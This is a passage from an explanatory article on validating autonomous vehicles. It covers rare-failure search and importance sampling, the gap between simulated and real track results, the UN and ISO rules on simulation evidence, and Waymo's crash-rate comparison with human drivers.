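The lowest scores tend to come from high-speed crashes, many of which no driver could have avoided. Tuncali and colleagues therefore looked for scores close to zero, where the car barely hits something at very low speed. Engineers can use these cases to locate the boundary between passing and failing.

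For settings with a few fixed values, Tuncali and colleagues used covering arrays, short lists of tests that include every combination of values for any two settings, or any three. Ten settings with four values each have more than a million full combinations, but a few dozen tests cover every pair of values. They cite studies in which combinations of two to four inputs accounted for over 90% of software failures. That pattern may not hold for neural networks, which can respond to many inputs at once.

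When each simulation takes a lot of computation, testers need to learn as much as possible from every run. In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model predicts how dangerous each untried scene would be and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The tester uses both to pick the next scene. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a motion planner on a simulated two-lane highway in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*. They found the planner's groups of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid of tests. However, a full grid is a weak baseline, because with ten values per setting, each extra setting makes it ten times larger. They also knew from the grid where the failures were, so they could stop once they had found one in each group, while a tester without that knowledge would have to guess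 when to stop.

Evolutionary search can find failures without a statistical model. Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) used it in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* to design roads on which a lane-keeping network fails. Their program favoured the roads on which the car strayed furthest from the centre of its lane, then combined and altered them to make new ones. The search found many different failures within a limited time.

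The number of failures a search finds can also be a misleading guide to the number of faults. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) built *SafePlanner*, a fuzzer for the planning software of Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system. In 20,635 tests, it found 520 cases in which the car crashed, got stuck or failed to complete its route. Kim and colleagues traced these to 15 root causes and patched four, which removed the hazards those four had caused. The planner is ordinary code written by programmers, so code coverage is a meaningful measure, and the tests exercised 63% of its decisions. More faults may remain in the other 37%.

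#### Scenes from crash reports

All these searches vary the details of a kind of scene that somebody has already chosen. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) took its kinds of scene from NHTSA's reports of 2,295 crashes involving automated cars. A language model rewrote the crash descriptions to suit a simulator, turned them into scenes and adjusted the details after trial runs, for example to bring two vehicles closer together. The researchers sorted the crashes into 20 groups and ran one scene from each. These 20 tests, some with roadworks, were enough to expose failures in a simple rule-based driver.

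Crash reports can suggest dangers that standard tests leave out. For instance, a common test for rear-end collisions varies only the two cars' speeds and ignores roadworks. But Parashar and Fan could use only 235 of the crashes. They dropped those with redacted descriptions and those in which a vehicle did anything other than go straight or turn, because other movements were harder to reproduce. Of the 235, 91% happened at intersections. Running one scene per group also discards information about how common each kind of crash is.

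Old failures may not reveal a new system's weaknesses. After simulated humanoid robots had learned to stay standing, Uesato and colleagues put them back in the situations where they had fallen during training. One of the five robots now stayed standing in all of these situations but still fell in others.

### Counting with weights

None of these searches gives a failure rate, because the tester does not record how strongly the search favoured dangerous scenes. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in use, which is the operational profile again, and let q(x) be its probability in the test. The tester draws n situations from q, runs them all and calculates

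estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the test includes a situation 1,000 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any q that gives some chance to every situation in which the system can fail. Espindle and colleagues used weights of this kind in their study of TCAS.

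Suppose that the true failure rate is one in a million runs. With plain sampling from p, the standard error as a fraction of the true rate is about

1/√(n × 10⁻⁶),

so reaching 10% takes 100 million runs, which will include about 100 failures. Now suppose that the tester has found a q under which a tenth of the runs fail, and that all the failures carry the same weight. That weight must be 10⁻⁶/0.1, or 10⁻⁵. The relative standard error is

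√(0.9/(0.1 × n)) = 3/√n,

which is 10% when n is 900. The tester would expect 90 failures, giving an estimate of 90 × 10⁻⁵/900, or one in a million. If each run lasts 20 seconds, this is five hours of simulated driving instead of 63 years.

The best possible q would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one run would give the exact answer. But building this q requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods try to approximate this q.

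### Approaching failure in stages

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tried an approximation called the cross-entropy method in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six vehicles on two kilometres of a Californian highway. Neural networks that imitated recorded human drivers controlled five of them, and the sixth was the tested car. The researchers measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. The method begins with ordinary traffic, takes the most dangerous 1% or so of the runs and changes q to make similar ones more common. It repeats this many times, each round starting from more dangerous traffic than the last. Under the final q, the other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster than in ordinary traffic.

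O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. That figure leaves out the runs used to find q. For the rarest event in one experiment, finding q took 500,000 runs, and another 100,000 weighted runs then gave an estimate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. Using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have given a smaller standard error, about 4.5. The method does better than plain sampling when failures are rarer or when finding q takes fewer runs. For a second car, which drove using a camera, finding q took only 20,000 runs.

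Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, also works in stages but needs no weights. The tester sets a series of thresholds, such as smaller and smaller distances between two vehicles, so that about a tenth of the runs that reach one threshold also reach the next. The failure rate is then the product of these fractions:

P(failure) = P(reach 1) × P(reach 2 | reached 1) × … × P(fail | reached the last).

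A tester can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure in six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next threshold. After the first stage, the tester makes small random changes to the runs that reached the previous threshold and keeps the changed runs that still reach it. If the runs within each stage were independent, 5,400 per stage (32,400 in all) would give a relative standard error of about 10%. In practice the tester needs more runs, because the changed runs resemble the ones they came from.

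Staged methods need a score that shows how close a run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues did not use them because their only signal was whether the system had failed. Even with a score, some failures have no near misses to detect. For example, if a detector misses pedestrians who wear a particular unusual coat, a run with a different coat may look perfectly safe.

### Learning from weaker versions

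Uesato and colleagues solved the problem of the missing score by using earlier versions of the tested system. Their humanoid robot fell only once in about 110,000 runs after training, which was too seldom to learn where it was weak. But half-trained versions had fallen often, and the records already existed. The researchers trained a network on those records to predict the chance of failure from each starting position. To find a failure, they drew many positions at random and ran the one with the highest prediction. To estimate the failure rate, they drew positions with probability

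q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x),

where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure. Because of the square root, a position that is 100 times as dangerous as another gets only 10 times as much extra attention, which leaves runs for moderately dangerous positions that together may cause many failures.

The table compares the number of runs needed for the humanoid and for a simulated racing car. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five versions of each system, so they do not divide exactly. An estimation method counts as successful if its estimates are within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

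| Task | Plain sampling | Guided by the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor saves far fewer runs when estimating a failure rate than when finding a failure, because the estimate has to include every kind of failure. The smaller saving still helped Uesato and colleagues compare 50 versions of the humanoid. Of these, 36 never failed in a long series of plain tests, so those tests could not rank them. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen from plain testing.

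The method depends on the final system failing in roughly the same situations as its weaker versions. A new kind of failure that appears late in training would be missing from the records. The researchers checked their estimates against up to 20 million ordinary runs. This was possible only because the failure rates were fairly high, and nobody could check an estimate of one in a billion this way.

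### A thousandfold saving on a simulated highway

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) report a much larger reduction in the testing needed in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time but occasionally make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a known probability that is used to weight the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to crashes, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data. In one trial this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and training succeeded where it had previously stalled.

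On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 1.58 out of 10 million runs in normal traffic and in 3.2 out of 1,000 runs with the trained vehicles. Plain sampling needed 190 million runs to reach the chosen precision, while the new method needed 91,000 on average, 2,100 times fewer. These figures do not include training, but the same trained vehicles also worked unchanged for a second driving model. Feng and colleagues later put a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. Across their experiments, they report that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in normal traffic.

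Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent with the trained vehicles, but the number of runs needed fell only by a factor of 2,100, because the crashes had unequal weights. A few crashes with large weights contributed much of the total, so the weighted test needed about 290 crashes to reach the required precision, while plain sampling needed about 30. Crash frequency alone would therefore overstate the reduction in runs by a factor of about ten.

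### Failures that the altered draws miss

Feng and colleagues also trained a version in which the surrounding vehicles learned from traffic generated by their own current behaviour. This version caused more crashes as training went on, but its weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Suppose, for example, that the true failure rate is one in a million, with half the failures caused by a car cutting in and half by a pedestrian stepping out at night. The tester's q produces many cut-ins but draws a fatal night-time scene only once in 100,000 runs. A test of 900 runs then has a 99% chance of including no such scene. If none appears, the estimate will be close to one in two million, half the true rate, and the calculated standard error will be small. In the remaining 1% of tests, one such scene appears with a weight of 0.05 and raises the estimate to more than 50 times the true rate.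 The average over many repeated tests is correct, but a tester who runs just one will almost certainly get an answer that is too low. If q never draws the night-time scene, the average will also be too low.

An obvious precaution is to take some of the runs from ordinary traffic. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, with

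q(x) = ε × p(x) + (1 − ε) × c(x),

where c(x) draws only situations that a predictor considers dangerous and ε is the share of ordinary draws. They also retrain or reweight the predictor during the test, because one that learned from a different driving system may look for danger in the wrong places. With ε at a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, and the test will eventually reach every failure. But "eventually" can be a long time. A failure that occurs once in 10 million ordinary runs will come up among the ordinary draws only once in 100 million runs of the test.

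The 3/p bound therefore still applies to failures that the predictor does not expect. If a million runs include 100,000 ordinary ones, and none of those fails outside the region marked as dangerous, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that such failures occur fewer than three times in 100,000 runs. To claim a rate below one in a billion, the tester would still need 3 billion ordinary runs. The tester can use fewer runs only with a separate reason to believe that nothing outside the region can fail, as engineers have in aircraft collision avoidance.

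#### Weights in many dimensions

Describing a traffic scene can take hundreds of numbers, and the scene's weight is often the product of one ratio for each number, so small changes multiply. Suppose every number follows a bell curve and the tester shifts it by a fifth of its standard deviation. For one number, this raises the average squared weight from 1 to e^0.04, or 1.04, a negligible increase. For 500 independent numbers, it rises to e^20, or about 485 million. If the failures don't depend on the shifted numbers, the tester needs roughly 485 million times as many runs to reach the same precision as without the shift.

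O'Kelly and colleagues described each scene with about 500 numbers, 404 of which were weights in the network that drove the other vehicles. They kept the calculation stable by allowing only very small changes to those weights and limited changes to the other numbers. This also limited how dangerous they could make the traffic, which may partly explain why they saved so much less testing than Feng and colleagues, who changed only selected vehicles at selected moments and so had far fewer ratios that differed from one.

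### How often does each situation really occur?

The estimated failure rate depends on the accuracy of p(x). More runs do not correct an error in p(x), and the standard error does not include it. If snow causes 80% of a car's failures and is twice as common as the tester assumed, the true failure rate is 1.8 times the estimate, even if the standard error is only 10%.

Rare failures make the problem worse because they often involve combinations of events that rarely appear in the traffic data. Suppose one trip in a thousand has a car ahead that brakes hard, and one in a thousand has an inattentive driver behind. A model that treats these events as independent predicts both together in one trip in a million. If heavy traffic makes both more likely, they could occur together in one trip in 10,000, and the model would underestimate the rate of crashes that need both by a factor of 100. Knight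 and Leveson's programs failed together for a similar reason.

Some assumptions about how often events happen do not come from data. O'Kelly and colleagues learned human driving behaviour from highway recordings but chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. They acknowledge that their method is most useful when p(x) is accurate, though it can still find dangerous scenes when it is not. In the ACAS X tests, the simulator left out the early warnings pilots get about nearby traffic, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were probably even rarer in reality than in the model.

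A tester can measure how much these assumptions affect the estimate without running the simulator again. If each run's record includes the situation and its probability under q, the tester can put a different p(x) into the formula and recalculate the failure rate in seconds, as long as q drew enough of the situations that the new p(x) makes common. If two plausible traffic models give failure rates that differ by a factor of ten, better traffic data will improve the estimate more than another million runs.

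## When does a simulated result hold in the real world?

With accurate traffic data, a simulated failure rate is a good estimate of how often the simulated car would fail in that traffic, but the real car may fail more or less often. Engineers call the difference between a system's behavior in simulation and in the real world the sim-to-real gap. To measure it, they have to run the same cases in both. Real-world tests are as slow and expensive as ever, so published comparisons are small.

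### Where the gap comes from

Simulated results can differ from real ones partly because simulated sensor data differs from real sensor data. A simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one, and computer-drawn images differ from photographs in ways that people don't notice. Adversarial examples show that differences too small to see can greatly change a network's output. Simulated images that look realistic to people can therefore still be a poor test of a pedestrian detector.

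Simulators also simplify tyres, brakes and the slope of the road. The computer matters too, because driving software that runs on a different machine in the simulator than in the car may process an image slightly earlier or later and make a different decision.

Human behavior is harder to model than a car's brakes. The TCAS simulations, for example, did not account for pilots who misunderstood a spoken instruction. Developers also build simulated traffic from recordings of human-driven cars, and pedestrians and drivers may treat a driverless car differently.

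Finally, the simulator may lack a situation that nobody thought to include, such as the pickup truck towed at an odd angle that led to a recall of Waymo's cars in 2024. Running cases in both simulation and the real world doesn't help, because there is no simulated case to compare with the real one.

### Twenty-three runs on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and real runs of a car that used Baidu's Apollo software. The researchers built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long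 the hesitation lasted, from one to three seconds. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres behind its front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed with settings close to those of failures, and two had passed with settings close only to those of safe cases. Setting up the equipment took eight people half a day, and doing about 25 runs took them another half a day.

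| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Near failure 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Near failure 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Near failure 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
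| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Eight track runs repeated cases that had failed in simulation. Five of them (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Another 15 runs repeated cases that had passed in simulation, and 14 of them (93.3%) were safe. Both percentages are rough, since even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 24% to 91% for the first and 68% to 99.8% for the second.

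The simulated distance was a poor guide to the car's real margin. In the third near-failure case, the simulated gap was 5.85 metres, wider than in one of the two cases the researchers considered clearly safe. On the track, the car almost hit the dummy in one run of that third case.

The 93.3% sounds reassuring, but it matters how many cases pass in simulation. Let q be the share of cases that fail in simulation, a the share of those that also fail in reality, and b the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Then

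real failure rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

With Fremont and colleagues' figures, the real failure rate is 0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067, or about 7.8%, nearly four times the simulated rate. More than four-fifths of the real failures would be in cases that passed in simulation. The true b is probably lower, because 10 of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to failure. But even if b were only 1%, the simulator would miss almost as many failures as it correctly predicted.

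#### Running the track tests again in simulation

Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment. The dummy's motor had no automatic trigger for this test, so someone had to start it by hand when a timer ran out. To remove that error, Fremont and colleagues replayed the dummy's recorded track movements in the simulator, running each test five times.

Fremont and colleagues compared the car's simulated and real paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two recorded movements in position or timing. The paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds. If a real car can be 5 metres from where the simulator puts it, a simulated gap has to be at least 7.5 metres to guarantee a real gap of 2.5 metres. In all seven cases, the simulated gap was less than 6 metres. They concluded that their simulator was good enough to choose track tests but not to provide guarantees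 about the real car.

The five simulations of the same test also differed by 1 to 4 metres or seconds. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. A tester who simulates each case only once could mistake this variation for part of the sim-to-real gap.

The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, mostly because Apollo kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and going ahead. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, while another unsafe run of the same case was a planning failure. A simulated failure can therefore recur on the track for a different reason, and an engineer who fixes only the simulated cause may leave the real one in place.

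### Combining simulated and real tests

An inaccurate simulator can still reduce the number of real tests a developer needs. Suppose a car's real gaps to other vehicles are always two metres smaller than its simulated ones. The simulated average is wrong, but the simulator correctly shows which scenes have smaller gaps than others.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with an old statistical method called control variates. The tester runs n scenes both in reality and in simulation, then runs k more scenes in simulation only. Let Fᵢ be the real result for scene i, Gᵢ the simulated result for the same scene, and G′ⱼ the result for an extra simulated scene. The estimate of average real performance is

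(1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) × Σ βG′ⱼ,

where β is a number that sets how much the simulator influences the answer. Put differently, the tester takes the average of the real results and corrects it for any luck in the choice of scenes. Say that 100 real runs have an average gap of 10 metres. In simulation, the same 100 scenes average 12 metres, while 10,000 other scenes average 11. The 100 scenes were evidently easier than usual. With β at 0.9, the estimate is 10 − 0.9 × (12 − 11), or 9.1 metres. It makes no difference that the simulator reads two metres too high, because that error is in both simulated averages and cancels out.

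This correction can remove only the part of the variation that the simulator predicts. If the tester can run unlimited simulations, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)).

It is smallest when β is Cov(F, G)/Var(G), which gives

(1/n) × (1 − ρ²) × Var(F).

Here ρ is the correlation between the paired results, and Var(F)/n is the variance from the real tests alone. At ρ = 0.7, the factor 1 − ρ² is 0.51, so the tester still needs about half as many real tests as without a simulator. At ρ = 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so the tester needs about a fifth as many. If the number of simulations is limited, the factor rises to 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n).

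The table applies the formula to correlations that Luo and colleagues measured. Two of the rows compare one simulator with another. The one standing in for the real world uses more compute and has traffic that reacts to the tested car, while the other uses less compute and has traffic that follows fixed paths.

| What the tester measures | Correlation | Real tests still needed, with unlimited simulation |
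|---|---|---|
| Speed error of a four-legged robot | 0.07 | 99.5% |
| How often a collision is less than a second away, at intersections (two simulators) | 0.43 | 82% |
| Average distance from a human driver's path, near long vehicles (two simulators) | 0.79 | 38% |
| Smallest distance to another vehicle, at real intersections | 0.995 | 1% |

For the real intersections, Luo and colleagues had 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated runs. The variance fell by 83%, and they calculate that reaching the same variance without the simulator would take 807 real runs. More simulated runs would have helped, because even a perfect simulator can't reduce the variance by more than 85% with only 781 extra runs.

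The simulator may predict crashes less accurately than it predicted the distance to the nearest vehicle, where the correlation was 0.995. It rebuilt each scene from the recording of the same drive, with the same driving policy. The distance to the nearest vehicle probably depends mostly on the scene, for instance on whether the road is busy or empty, so any simulator that copies the positions of the other cars will get most of it right.

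The four-legged robot shows that a simulator may help very little. Its controller had learned to walk in simulation, and the researchers compared how closely it followed commanded speeds in simulation and on a real robot. With 200 pairs and 400 extra simulated runs, the variance fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs would now be as good as 200 real trials, but this leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. Including them brings the total to 195, a saving of only five real trials.

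### Betting on a bank of simulators

A developer may have many simulators, or many versions of one with different settings for friction and weight, and not know which is best. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) proposes treating each as a gambler that predicts the result of the next real trial, and giving more influence to those that predict well.

Before each real trial, an algorithm combines the simulators' predictions into an average m with variance v. It compares m with τ, the current estimate from the real trials so far, and bets that the next result will be above or below τ. The stake is

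b = λ × |m − τ| / v, up to a maximum of 1,

where λ controls how boldly the algorithm bets. The final estimate is an average of the real results in which each trial counts in proportion to its stake. Simulated results never enter the average directly.

Mahboob and colleagues prove that this beats a plain average when it reduces variance by more than the square of the bias that the unequal weights introduce. The algorithm also tracks an imaginary sum of money that grows when its bets succeed. If the simulators had no predictive value, this sum would reach 20 times its starting value at most 5% of the time, so strong growth is evidence that they do have predictive value.

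In their real experiment, a robot arm moved a bucket to a target 102 millimetres away. The researchers ran 119 trials, took the average error across all of them as the reference, and checked how close each method came to it from sets of 30 trials. The simulators were a wide range of made-up probability distributions for the error and did not model the robot. Most banks of simulators gave better estimates than plain averaging, particularly later in each set. One bank, which the researchers had deliberately skewed towards low values, didn't help.

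The stake formula suggests why the skewed bank failed. When the running estimate agrees with the simulators' prediction, the stake falls to almost nothing, so later trials barely affect the estimate. The estimate therefore tends to settle near the prediction, which helps when the prediction is good. For independent trials, unequal weights chosen without regard to the results can only increase the variance, so the improvement has to come from this tendency to stay near the prediction. The control variate method is safer for a claim about safety, since a bad simulator only makes it less efficient. With betting, a bank of simulators that are all too optimistic could make the estimate too optimistic.

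### How regulators judge a simulator

A regulator who receives simulated evidence has to decide whether to believe it. On 24 June 2026, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved two sets of requirements for cars that do all the driving in at least some conditions. The two have the same contents but different legal effects, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

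UN Regulation No. 185 (UN document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137) comes under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including the European Union's members and Japan. Once the regulation applies, an approval in one of these countries is valid in the others, so one authority's opinion of a simulator can allow a car to be sold in dozens of countries. The regulation is not yet in force, and a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that this would take about one month, which conflicts with the notice.

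Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties also include the United States, China and Canada. The regulation isn't directly binding. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it can't.

#### Virtual, track and road evidence

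Both regulations require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, says the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

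The manufacturer has to show that its test environments are credible, including tracks and roads as well as simulators (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Including tracks is sensible, because a hand-operated dummy caused a lot of trouble at GoMentum. An amendment to the global technical regulation, proposed two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and limits (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). London, who works for the driving-simulator company rFpro, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft also called for estimates of error and explanations of any mismatch with real tests, but set no fixed level of realism.

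If the authority isn't satisfied, it can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. It can also run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. A European Commission proposal from April 2026 would allow these tests to be virtual too, as long as they stay within what the simulator can do.

These rules set few numerical limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained to the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after deployment than on fixed tests with pass marks. A single pass mark for simulators would be hard to justify, because a simulator accurate enough to test lane keeping may be useless for testing pedestrian detection. But without one, two authorities could reach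 opposite conclusions about the same simulator. Official guidance on interpreting the rules might reduce such differences, but it was still a draft in the summer of 2026.

#### The ISO scheme

ISO (2026), the international standards body, published a scheme for making these judgements more consistent on 7 October. ISO/PAS 34506:2026 covers "virtual test environments", meaning the simulator and the models and software around it. It assesses an environment at three levels, which Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists as:

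- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its developers built it
- the way in which testers use it.

A simulator that performs well in one use may be unsuitable for another. Simulated camera images that match real ones on dry roads in daylight are weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for snow at night. Assessors also have to rely partly on how carefully the developers checked their models, because nobody can compare every possible simulated scene with a real one. DO-178B similarly accepted good development practice for aviation software in place of a measurement that nobody could make.

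A manufacturer can use the ISO scheme to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's own requirements.

### Can a simulator be trusted on rare events?

Almost all paired tests cover ordinary driving, because that is mostly what real cars record. Developers want simulators largely for the dangerous moments missing from those recordings.

Some of a simulator's accuracy on common events should carry over to rare ones, because many rare events are unusual combinations of common things. A child running out from behind a van is rare, but vans, children and braking are all familiar, and a simulator that models each well may also model the combination well. Engineers can also check the parts separately under extreme conditions, for example by braking hard on a wet track or photographing a dummy in artificial fog. Feng and colleagues tested a real car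 among simulated vehicles, so the brakes and steering were real, although the car's own sensors couldn't detect the simulated traffic.

A model can fit ordinary events perfectly and still be wrong about extreme ones. Suppose a simulated car can brake at 9 metres per second squared, while the real one can manage only 7 on the same road surface. Gentle stops, at 2 or 3 metres per second squared, will be identical in both. In an emergency stop from 50 kilometres an hour, the simulated car needs 10.7 metres and the real one needs 13.8, so only the real car would hit a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. Thousands of paired tests in normal traffic would not reveal this error.

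A search for crashes in simulation will also find places where the simulator is wrong in a way that causes crashes, because any simulated crash counts as a success. When Fremont and colleagues ran simulated failures on a track, three of the eight runs were safe. False alarms like these waste engineers' time but are fairly harmless, because a tester can check each reported failure on a track. False passes are more dangerous, because there are far too many simulated passes to check.

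#### Why statistics cannot fill the gap

The control variate method doesn't solve this. Luo and colleagues state that it estimates average performance and may miss safety-critical behaviour in rare conditions. It can estimate a failure rate if each failure is scored as 1 and everything else as 0, but this only modestly reduces the number of real runs needed. If failures are very rare and equally common in simulation and reality, ρ is almost exactly the share of simulated failures that recur in reality. With Fremont and colleagues' figure of 62.5%, the factor 1 − ρ² is 0.61. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million plain runs, so even with unlimited simulation the method would need about 61 million real ones. The tester would also need to see a good number of failures in the paired runs to measure ρ.

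The formula for the real failure rate leads to the same difficulty. As the simulated rate q approaches zero, the real rate approaches b, the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Running more simulations doesn't reduce b, and only real runs can measure it. Under the 3/p bound, showing with 95% confidence that b is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 real runs without a failure. At the pace of Fremont and colleagues' track tests, with the equipment already set up, testing one scenario this way would take eight people about 60 working days. Showing that b is below one in a million would take them about 240 years.

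A simulated failure rate of one in a billion is therefore weak evidence that the real rate is anywhere near that low, unless the developer has some other reason to believe that the simulator includes every cause of failure. Engineers come closest to having such a reason in aircraft collision avoidance, and even there the simulations left out the pilots' misunderstanding.

For cars, the only practical source of millions of real runs is a fleet in service. This is a good reason for the monitoring that both UN regulations require after deployment, but some of the evidence about b will arrive only once the cars are carrying passengers.

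## What did driverless cars on public roads reveal?

Waymo has the best-documented driverless fleet in service, carrying passengers in 15 American cities. By 2021 it had also run more than 15 billion miles in simulation. Its record therefore gives some idea of which failures a very large test programme finds and which it misses.

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) calculates that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June, the latest date covered by Waymo's figures, the total was 271.3 million miles and the reduction was 95%. The counts in the first three rows of the table were calculated from the published percentages and differences.

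| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Any injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |

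Even a count as small as three can support a strong claim. It is consistent with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark of 58 is right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

### How Waymo built the benchmark

Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate by dividing the number of police-recorded crashes in the counties where its cars operate by the miles that passenger vehicles drove there. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. They count Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, which cover even minor contact. Both counts include crashes no matter who was at fault.

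NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so that comparison probably slightly understates the reduction. But Waymo classifies its own serious crashes from police reports, and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Counting two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

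According to Quartz's summary of *Los Angeles Times* coverage, analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that severe crashes are too rare to give large counts. Critics also want more independent studies, because most of the data comes from Waymo or its partners.

The objection about independence has some merit, because Waymo's researchers chose the method. But Waymo publishes its data and has put its methods through peer review, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, whom Waymo quotes in its announcement, thinks the consistency of the results across cities supports them. Waymo also took part in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, or 90% fewer than for people driving recent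 models. Errors in police records would not affect that study, because it used insurance claims.

The objection about mapped roads limits where the result applies. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also reflects how people drive now, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

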